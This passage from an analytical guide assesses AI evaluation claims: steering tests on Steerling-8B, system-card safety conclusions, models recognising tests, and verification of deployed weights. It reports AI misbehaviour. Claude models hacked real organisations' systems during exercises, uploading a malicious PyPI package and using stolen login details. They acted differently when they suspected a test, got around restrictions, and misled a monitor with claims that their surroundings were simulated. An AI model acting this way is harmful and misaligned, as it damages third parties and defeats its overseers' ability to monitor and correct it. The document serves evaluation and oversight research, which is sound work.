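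Part of the remaining gain could be superficial, since one of the rewards was for favouring a concept's typical words. A judge looking for "multiple explicit supporting details" may give a high score to text full of such words. People could check this by reading a sample without knowing which texts came from the steered model.

These scores are not comparable with those in AxBench, although Madsen and colleagues write that they followed its protocol. They left out the instruction score, which falls as steering gets stronger. They also calculated the overall score from the average concept score and the average quality score, whereas Wu and colleagues calculated it for each text and then averaged. Suppose half of the texts are fluent but off topic and the other half on topic but unreadable. Both averages are 1, so the first method gives an overall score of 1, while the second gives 0. When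 the overall score is calculated for each text, steering scores 0.843 before the extra training and 0.963 after it, but there is no such figure for prompting.

The results also depend heavily on the set-up. The February post and the last row of the table apparently describe the same weights, but the June test found much more of the concept and lower quality. Stronger steering, different concepts or different prompts would explain that. In June the team started every text from the same prompt. *Beyond Steering Vector* found that steering scores vary more from prompt to prompt than from concept to concept, so testing 72 concepts on a single prompt is a narrower test than the number of concepts suggests.

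Neither test included random directions. The team also ran its five-benchmark check of the steering phases with steering switched off, so the scores don't show how well the model does a user's arithmetic while being steered towards landlord-tenant law.

### An outside test on medical messages

The month after the release, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether steering could correct mistakes that matter (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026). They asked models whether each of 400 messages about patients contained a hazard that needed action. A physician wrote half the messages, the other half came from real Medicaid records, and physicians had decided the right answers. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards.

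The steering results come from the physician-written half, where the model had detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each message, the team found the 20 concepts whose values differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving that message out of the calculation. It then replaced those concepts' values with fixed numbers from 0 to 1.

| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) |
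|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Basu and colleagues treat the first row as the best of the fixed settings. It did no better than random concepts (p = 0.84), and the model detected fewer hazards than before. They conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general, not from these concepts.

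The random control suggests an even simpler explanation, that the answers changed because of random sampling. Almost all of the model's concept values were already close to zero, averaging about 0.0001, so setting random concepts to zero should have changed almost nothing. Yet 55 of the 132 answers changed. The team had sampled the original answers randomly, so the model might have answered differently on a second run even without steering. If it had the same 36% chance of detecting every hazard, a second unsteered run would turn about 30 misses into detections and about 30 detections into misses. The control's counts were close to that, at 26 and 29. Basu and colleagues do not report a second unsteered run, which would have shown how many answers change through sampling alone.

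The study found no sign that these concepts control whether the model detects a hazard, but it doesn't show that steering ruined half of the correct answers. The model could barely do the task before steering, when it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages.

There are other reasons not to read too much into the result:

- Steerling-8B was a base model, and the task was an instruction. A model that doesn't reliably follow instructions may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its concepts.
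- Software scored the answers by looking for phrases such as "call 911". With a refined list, the number of detected hazards rose from 51 to 62.
- Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as coming from a "curated medical atlas". Atlas is a general library built mostly from web text, so it may have few concepts suited to medical triage.
- They replaced values in the final sum and did not add directions in the layers, which is the method Guide Labs used in its own tests.

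The team also tested a second model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which does follow instructions. Adding a direction that separated detected from missed hazards fixed 19 of 79 misses and broke only 4 of 65 detections. The team calculated that direction from the same cases it then tested, which makes this far better result less reliable. The comparison of methods also leaves out the harmless messages, so a direction that made the model write "call 911" every time would count as fixing every miss and breaking nothing.

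No post that Guide Labs had published by June 18, 2026, has a title that suggests a reply, and nobody appears to have repeated the test. A fairer version would use the instruction-following model, add directions in the layers, run each condition several times and have people read the answers.

### When steering carries over to new cases

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of when steering can be trusted. It examined directions calculated from pairs of examples, one with the target behaviour and one without, and found that steering worked better when the differences within the pairs pointed roughly the same way. If they point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. A tester can check how closely the differences align before steering. Guide Labs' model learns its directions in training instead, but a similar check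 could show whether the model represents a concept such as "risk" the same way in medical and financial text.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026; this Nguyen is not the one at Guide Labs). The team gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The team tried to steer the models towards mentioning the hint.

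This worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. On general knowledge questions, the share of its answers that mentioned the hint rose from 62% to 89%. The gain was 10 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks and 6 on difficult science questions. A direction calculated from one kind of hint worked about as well on other kinds. The two smaller models mostly showed little or no effect, so a company cannot assume that a result for one model holds for the next.

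The study is also a good example of how to report results. The team counted the answers that got worse as well as those that improved, and reported that accuracy fell by up to 7 points and broken text became 2 to 3 points more common. They also considered whether steering might simply draw the model's attention to the hint and make it follow the hint more. On the general knowledge questions, the model chose the hinted answer slightly more often (35% of the time, up from 32%), but the share of those choices in which it didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

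### Why control of topics is not control of safety

Most of the evidence for Steerling-8B concerns topics, which are the easiest to steer. A text is about landlords if it contains enough words like "lease" and "deposit", and adding a direction raises the scores of those words. Safe behaviour is a decision that depends on the request. The word "explosive" can appear in a recipe for a bomb, in a refusal to give one and in a safety leaflet, so changing its score doesn't determine which of the three the model writes. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a related criticism of AxBench, that its concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features instead of explicit definitions of behaviour.

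Steering for safety also needs a different standard of success. A writer who wants a text about baseball can discard a failure and try again, but one failure in ten may be far too many when the request is for help with a weapon. People who want dangerous help will also keep rewording their requests until one works. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering direction worked on some inputs and had the opposite effect on others. As its title indicates, the paper is about steering that makes a model misbehave more broadly. An average over ordinary prompts would not reveal either problem.

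*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is closer to the kind of test needed to support a safety claim. Its tasks include refusal, hallucination and whether a model accepts correction. A steering method has to control the behaviour, preserve the model's abilities and withstand altered prompts, all at one fixed setting. Methods that look good on unaltered prompts often fail under these conditions.

The only direct safety evidence for Steerling-8B is still the fall in harmful answers from 80% to 29% that Guide Labs reported in March. That test has no results on harmless requests, no random control and no quality scores. Without these, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from damaging the model, since a model that writes nonsense is also harmless. If suppressing random concepts at the same strength had, for example, cut harmful answers to 40%, damage would explain most of the reduction.

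### Reporting a steering claim

In addition to the items that any model claim needs, a company should publish:

- The steering method, the layers and positions it changes, the strength, and the data used to choose that strength.
- How many concepts and prompts it tested, how it chose them, and whether the model had practised steering with the same concepts in training.
- The share of concepts that failed at every strength, with rare concepts reported separately.
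- Concept and quality scores at several strengths, with the overall score calculated for each text.
- Results for a well-written prompt, random directions of the same length and a repeated unsteered run, all on the version of the model that customers get.
- Scores on unrelated tasks while steering is switched on.
- For corrections, the number of errors fixed, the number of right answers broken and the false alarms on cases that needed no action.
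- For safety, results on the harmful behaviour itself, on harmless requests that resemble it, and on prompts that someone wrote to defeat the steering.

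## Checking the safety conclusions in a system card

Guide Labs has published only one set of safety figures for Steerling-8B. The largest laboratories publish hundreds of results in a system card, but most readers see only the conclusions, for example that a model is below the company's danger threshold. To check such a conclusion, an outsider can work backwards through four links:

- Threshold: which ability or behaviour the company would count as dangerous.
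- Test: how well the task stands in for that ability or behaviour.
- Elicitation: how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.
- Score: what the model got, and which score would have reversed the conclusion.

The quickest way to find the weakest part of a safety argument is usually to ask which score would have reversed its conclusion. If no score would have, the decision was based on something other than the scores, and an outside reader should examine that basis.

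### A conclusion about biological weapons

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models.

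For each automated test, Anthropic named a score that it would consider notable.

| Test | Level | Notable score | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks | CB-1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 people | Reached |
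| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Reached |

The CB-1 results are mixed, but they hardly affected the classification. Anthropic says it would have treated the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, which is a cautious default.

The CB-2 tests also could not have established that a model had reached CB-2, because Anthropic calls the abilities they measure necessary but not sufficient. A low score might have ruled out CB-2, but every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already passed the threshold on the virus shell test.

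The decision therefore rested on exercises with people. Anthropic considers one of these its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. In it, six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams had a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one beat all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

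Teams without a specialist took the top two places, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise doesn't show whether the specialists would have won without it. There were also only six teams, and if they had all been equally good, teams without a specialist would still have taken the top two places one time in five.

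Anthropic decided that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold, mainly because the experts who tested it found that it rarely had original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. For example, it carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. These are sensible reasons, but Anthropic doesn't say how much originality would have been enough. The main weakness is the threshold itself, which describes an expert's role, because nobody has specified what test result would match that description.

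Elicitation is a smaller weakness. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, lower than two earlier models, because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks. Anthropic did not take this as a loss of ability, which seems right. But prompting the model to include every step might have raised the score above 0.80.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that block advanced biology, rather than relying on its CB-2 conclusion alone. A wrong conclusion would therefore do less damage, as long as the filters work.

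### Conclusions without a stated threshold

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety work, examined whether the companies' published tests supported their conclusions. He found that they mostly did not (AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to its High threshold for biological risk but had not crossed it. Of the four biology tests it reported, OpenAI described one as nearly too easy to be useful, and its model matched or beat experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman saw nothing in these results that ruled out dangerous ability, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model lacked it. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this was little reassurance because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous.

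The conclusions about hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level exercises, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would have worried it. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.

A company can also change which test results it treats as reassuring. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said that one set of biology tests had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those tests, without mentioning the earlier statement. Readers can catch this only by comparing each card with the one before it.

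Stein-Perlman's review shows that the published evidence did not support the conclusions, though they may still be true. For example, Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, even though the company gave no threshold. No company appears to have published a direct reply. Reed and colleagues later found the same gap in all three reports they scored.

### One virology test in two versions

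Even with a stated threshold, a company can reach the wrong conclusion by choosing the wrong version of a test. OpenAI gave o3 an early form of VCT, which asks about problems in laboratory work, and had the model pick one correct answer from several. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report how both models scored when SecureBio gave them that version.

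| Version | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

On the harder version, o3 scores nine points higher than o1 and twice the human expert average of 22%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, though a ceiling of 59% would be strange unless many of the remaining questions were faulty. The early version also had slightly different questions, which could explain part of the change. The tie was poor evidence that o3 had not improved.

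OpenAI disclosed the format. It can't be blamed for ignoring SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after the o3 report came out, but it could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference. We can't tell whether a score of 44% would have reversed OpenAI's conclusion, because OpenAI had not said which score would.

### Low scores from weak elicitation

A low score can also mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. AI Lab Watch gives several examples, which Stein-Perlman admits are cherry-picked:

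- On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude Sonnet. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still did not have dangerous hacking ability, so the conclusion was right, but Meta's tests had not shown it.
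- Google DeepMind recalculated its only test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic once planned to count ten attempts for this reason, but later reported results for a single attempt.

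The right number depends on how people would use the model. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone who can't tell a good laboratory plan from a bad one gains much less from having ten. A company should report both figures and explain which one its conclusion depends on.

### Conclusions about alignment

An alignment conclusion is about what a model tends to do rather than how capable it is, so the tester has to guess which situations will bring out bad behaviour.

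For the June card, Anthropic ran about 2,900 simulated sessions with each model, based on about 1,450 scenarios. One AI model set up each scenario and played the user, and another scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen scales. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores can support its conclusion that Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, but they can't show by themselves that the risk is "very low", as Anthropic says in one chapter, or "low", as it says in the summary.

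Anthropic also searched records of the model's use inside the company and found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs). Even a rate that low could mean almost 100 cases in every million completions. For behaviour that could do serious harm, readers need the number of cases and a description of the worst one.

A company can also raise an alignment score without making the model behave better elsewhere. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task.

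Readers therefore need to know how closely the training resembled the tests. Anthropic says the alignment tests in the June card shared no prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs with the model's training, except where marked. Outsiders can't check this without the training data.

### When the model recognises the test

A good alignment score is weak evidence if the model knew that it was in a test, since it may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, recognises a share *r* of them, and misbehaves at rate *m* in the others. The tester then observes

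$$\text{observed rate} = (1-r)\,m$$

If the observed rate is 1%, the true rate *m* is 2% when the model recognises half the tests and 10% when it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises all of them, the tester learns nothing about *m*.

Anthropic tried to measure recognition in Mythos 5 in three ways:

- It checked how strongly the model's internal signal pointed in directions calculated from pairs of prompts, such as one that described a test and one that described an ordinary conversation.
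- It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the internal signal into a short description in words, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned a test.
- It asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test. The question itself may have prompted suspicion.

Recognition rates were high by all three methods. Scenarios built from employees' real coding sessions raised the least suspicion. But the methods often gave different results for the same session and were only weakly correlated, so nobody has a reliable value for *r*.

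More realistic scenarios would help only partly. In one test, a purchasing assistant receives a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, which would look suspicious however carefully someone wrote it. Anthropic points out that a real request of this kind might look just as fake to the model, which would make the test representative, but Anthropic has no comparable real cases to check this against.

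Anthropic also tried to suppress recognition by subtracting three of the directions from the model's internal signal in 200 scenarios. As a control, it subtracted five unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Subtracting one of the test-related directions made Mythos 5 mention tests less often and misbehave more. Subtracting the other two had smaller or less consistent effects. Because behaviour did not change dramatically, Anthropic thinks recognition is probably not hiding extreme misbehaviour.

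This is useful evidence, but some of the unrelated directions changed the misbehaviour score by a comparable amount, so the increase may have had little to do with recognising tests. Also, a model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them.

The problem affects Claude Sonnet 5 as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic reports in the Sonnet 5 system card that the model says significantly more often than earlier models did that it suspects it is being tested.

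### What the June audits missed

Seven weeks after the June card, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In September Anthropic published a longer alignment assessment and added a fourth incident.

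The assessment treats the incident involving Mythos 5 as the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

The June card correctly reported that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had not found out how severe these actions could be. It now says that its audits before release found no sign of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

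Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

Two experiments with Mythos 5 support the revision. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of each action, without the rest of the session, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that it might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned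 that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. So recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, and the formula above doesn't apply to tests like this one.

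A configuration error can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

The September assessment also says that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release, one with exercises that reward the model for accepting that a task is blocked. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. This is the same error as treating "no significant difference" between two benchmark scores as proof that they are equal.

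Readers of the June card had only a hint that such choices existed. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions, and published the model's review. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions because of decisions that the draft did not explain.

In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing the incidents. Readers of this card can at least see what kind of evidence changed the conclusion.

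### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic uses interpretability tools in its cards mainly to look for differences between what a model writes and what its internal signal represents. In one example from the June card, testers asked Mythos 5 about an image that was missing. The model described the image in detail, while the autoencoder's descriptions of its internal signal repeatedly mentioned fabrication. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder's descriptions can themselves be fabricated. They show that the model associates a situation with an idea, not that the model is acting on that idea.

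Some figures in the September assessment have better controls than others. One tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The difference is small, but the matched text gives readers a baseline for interpreting the 11.6%. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the internet simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested it was real. Anthropic reports no comparable control for this figure, so readers can't tell how often the tool would produce such descriptions by mistake.

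In another analysis, Anthropic looked for signs that a second model was making excuses to continue its task. It found them in 10 of the 210 answers where the model continued, and found no reliable sign in answers where it stopped. If the second group was only the 15 other answers to the same question, finding nothing there is weak evidence, because a tool that flagged 5% of answers at random would also find nothing about half the time. Anthropic says that its interpretability results only weakly suggest a mismatch.

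These tools are better at raising suspicion of dishonesty than at ruling it out. Researchers can investigate a sign of dishonesty by other means, but if a tool finds none, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed something. A company that uses internal measurements to reassure readers should therefore also report how often the tool finds known problems.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. But the company's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

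Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards methods it can test on practical tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's earlier work on test recognition, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. OpenAI's findings on how easily people can monitor GPT-6 Astra are a different kind of evidence because they concern the model's written chain of thought.

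Outsiders can't repeat the measurements of Mythos 5's internal signal without the weights, but they can check the analyses that use only text, because Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident. Anyone can read the model's reasoning in the transcript, or ask another model whether the results of Mythos 5's actions look real.

Outsiders can also check whether each figure has a control beside it and whether the developer states how it used its monitoring in training. Anthropic says that it never used the scores from its internal monitoring directly as a training signal for Mythos 5, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had found. Avoiding direct training on the scores reduces but does not remove the risk that the model learned to look good in the monitoring.

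### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. Anthropic's June card contains the material for several safety cases. In it, Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 can't replace the best weapons experts, that filters stop the public from using Fable 5 to make known weapons, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own.

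Writing out every step makes gaps easier to spot. It also shows how small doubts add up. If an argument needs five independent steps to all be right, and each has a 95% chance, the whole argument has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of holding.

Companies can compensate by adding layers of protection, but the layers have to fail for different reasons. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI transcript, because the model's written claims about a simulation misled the monitor as well. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A safety case would therefore have been wrong to count the model's good judgement and this monitor as two separate protections. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the session, but the testers had left them off, as is usual in hacking tests.

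### Reporting a safety conclusion

In addition to the items that any model claim needs, a company should publish:

- The threshold, and the result on each test that would have reversed the conclusion, as McCaslin and colleagues also recommend.
- How the company combined the results, and which ones decided the matter.
- How human experts did on the same test in the same format.
- Scores for one attempt and for several.
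- For exercises with people, the results of a similar group that worked without the model.
- For alignment tests, how closely the scenarios resemble the training, and the number and severity of failures as well as their rate.
- How often the model recognised the tests, measured in more than one way, and how it behaved in those it did not seem to recognise.
- For measurements of a model's internal signal, a control, the tool's error rates, and whether the measurements influenced training.
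- Other versions that the company considered releasing, with their safety scores.
- Real incidents since the last card, and whether the tests in that card gave any warning of them.

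## Having outsiders repeat the tests

Anyone with a suitable graphics card can rerun most of Steerling-8B's benchmark tests. The model needs about 18 GB of memory, which the best gaming cards have. Guide Labs publishes a script for six of the seven tests in its comparison with rival models, all except MATH. The script is based on a common evaluation harness that also runs LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, so an outsider could do what Guide Labs did not and test all three models with the same software.

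### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction, which reruns the same test on the same model, can uncover errors in the reported number caused by wrong settings, the wrong model version, a lucky run or a typo. If OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench tests had been reproducible, an outsider could have found the error before OpenAI did.

A reproduction can't uncover faults in the test, because a wrong answer key gives everyone the same wrong score. A second run would probably give Steerling-8B about the same 44.4 on GSM8K, without revealing whether training on the practice questions had inflated the score. Checking for that requires a replication, which tests the same claim with new materials, in this case newly written mathematics problems.

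A failed replication is harder to interpret than a successful one. Basu and colleagues tried to correct medical errors by steering Steerling-8B, but they changed both the steering method and the prompts that Guide Labs had used, so either change could explain the failure. It is usually best to reproduce the original result first and then change one thing at a time.

Reproduction materials can also supply details that a report leaves out. Guide Labs' script runs the harness's standard ARC-Challenge task, which uses the older of the two question formats. This supports the earlier guess that Steerling-8B and OLMo 2 were tested in different formats.

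Research that uses a model doesn't necessarily check the claims made about it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) applied Steerling-8B's concept scores to 45 medical prompts to explain why examples in the prompt had made the model more overconfident. The largest changes were in general procedural and reasoning concepts, not medical ones. That result is interesting if the concept labels are accurate, but the experiment didn't test whether they were.

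### What each level of access allows

| Access | Interpretability | Steering | Benchmark parity | Safety | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Read the explanations the company displays | Try the controls the company offers | Rerun public tests | Attack the product with its filters on | GPT-6 Astra |
| Weights | Change internal variables, with random controls | Vary the strength, prompts and directions | Fix the version and settings as well | Test without filters, or after further training | Steerling-8B |
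| Training data and code | Retrain with shuffled labels | Retrain without the steering phases | Search the data for test questions | Compare training examples with the safety tests | OLMo 2 |
| Confidential access | Test internals, if the company agrees | Test internals, if the company agrees | See unpublished runs | Read incident records and internal reviews | Claude Opus 4.6, for METR |

The first three rows build on each other, but confidential access is separate. A reviewer inside a company may read documents that nobody else sees but have no access to the weights.

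Steerling-8B belongs in the second row. Guide Labs released the weights for research and evaluation, with code for running the model but not for training it. The company names two public datasets it trained on, Nemotron-CC-HQ and Dolmino Mix, but it used its own augmented version of the first, which the package does not include. In June 2026 the model's code page still listed training-data attribution as a future feature.

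The same page had a "stay tuned" note for readers who wanted an instruction-following version, so outsiders relying on that release could not check the 89.3% concept share that Madsen and colleagues report for that version. But they could calculate the base model's unpublished labelled share, because one of Guide Labs' notebooks splits each token's score into labelled, unlabelled and residual parts.

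Lack of access to the training code and labelled text is a bigger obstacle to the tests in the third row than cost. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, repeating Steerling-8B's main training run would cost about $320,000. But the shuffled-label control needs only a small model. Training the largest of Madsen and colleagues' small models took about 1/250 of the computing power, or roughly $1,300 worth, which an outside laboratory could afford.

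### Is the tested model the released one?

Outside testers need to ask how the developer ran its own test. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of questions (180, versus Epoch's 290). With sets of that size, the standard error of the difference is under 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

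The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the public o3 was a different model. OpenAI's original figure may have been accurate for the version it tested, but customers never received that version.

The other case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it second, and mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score. The downloadable version entered the leaderboard at about 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta had not followed its policy as expected.

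If a model's weights are public, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weight files, and testers can easily confirm that their copy matches. Steerling's page in the Python software library gives a hash for each file of the software, but the software downloads the weights separately, by name. If Guide Labs replaced the weights under the same name, testers running the same code would be testing a different model, so they should record the hash of the weights too. Scores could differ greatly, as they did on MMLU between the two saved versions of the base model.

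A company with a closed model can publish a hash too. Outsiders can't check it, but an auditor with access could later. The company should hash its filters and standing instructions along with the weights, because changing the filters or instructions can alter the product's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

**Statistical tests.** Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they run on their own servers. To save money, they may serve a compressed copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), sent the same prompts to such a service and to a reference copy of the model, then compared the two sets of answers using

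$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are two answers from the reference copy, *y* and *y′* are two from the service, and *k* measures how similar two texts are, for example by the share of positions where they have the same character. Suppose answers from the same source match at 60% of positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 50%. The result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both sources ran the same model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the 0.2, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time.

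With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting an altered model. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original weights. A software bug or a different number format can also cause such differences, so they don't prove deceit.

The method needs a reference copy, which the public doesn't have for a closed model. People can still save the model's answers from release day and compare them with later ones. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues trialled their daily benchmark in late July 2026 and found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days. OpenAI reported a change to the model on July 29. The comparison shows that something changed, but it can't show whether the release-day model was the one described in the system card.

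**Secure hardware.** Some processors can keep a program's memory private and sign a statement of which software they have loaded. That software can then hash the weights, so a customer can compare the signed hash with the one in the system card. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured how much these protections slow Nvidia's processors. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for large models.

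Such a signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. In 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000, and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's guarantee. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an AI company has if it owns its data centre.

A company can also use a cryptographic proof to show that an answer came from weights with a certain fingerprint, without revealing the weights. The proof needs no trusted hardware, but it is slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An ordinary pass takes well under a second, and a long answer requires hundreds of passes.

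Spot checks are cheaper. The company keeps a compact record of the model's internal signal for each answer, and an auditor with the weights recomputes a random sample. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in its tests the method caught every change of model, prompt or number format. If a company uses the wrong model for a share *f* of requests, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one case is

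$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the results would fail when repeated, repeating 60 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Random checks like these are probably the most practical method for a large closed model, though the auditor still needs the weights or secure access to them.

### When developers' and outsiders' scores differ

Developers and outsiders seldom both report scores for the same model and test. In Ghosh and colleagues' collection, the share of results that came only from the developer was highest for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%). For safety benchmarks it was 0.8%. This low figure offers limited reassurance because the collection consists mostly of public benchmarks, and companies do much of their safety testing with private scenarios that nobody else can run.

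More than half of the results from several organisations in that collection differed by over 5%, but this doesn't mean that developers exaggerate. Some of the disagreements may be between two outside groups, and a developer's result can be lower than an outsider's as well as higher.

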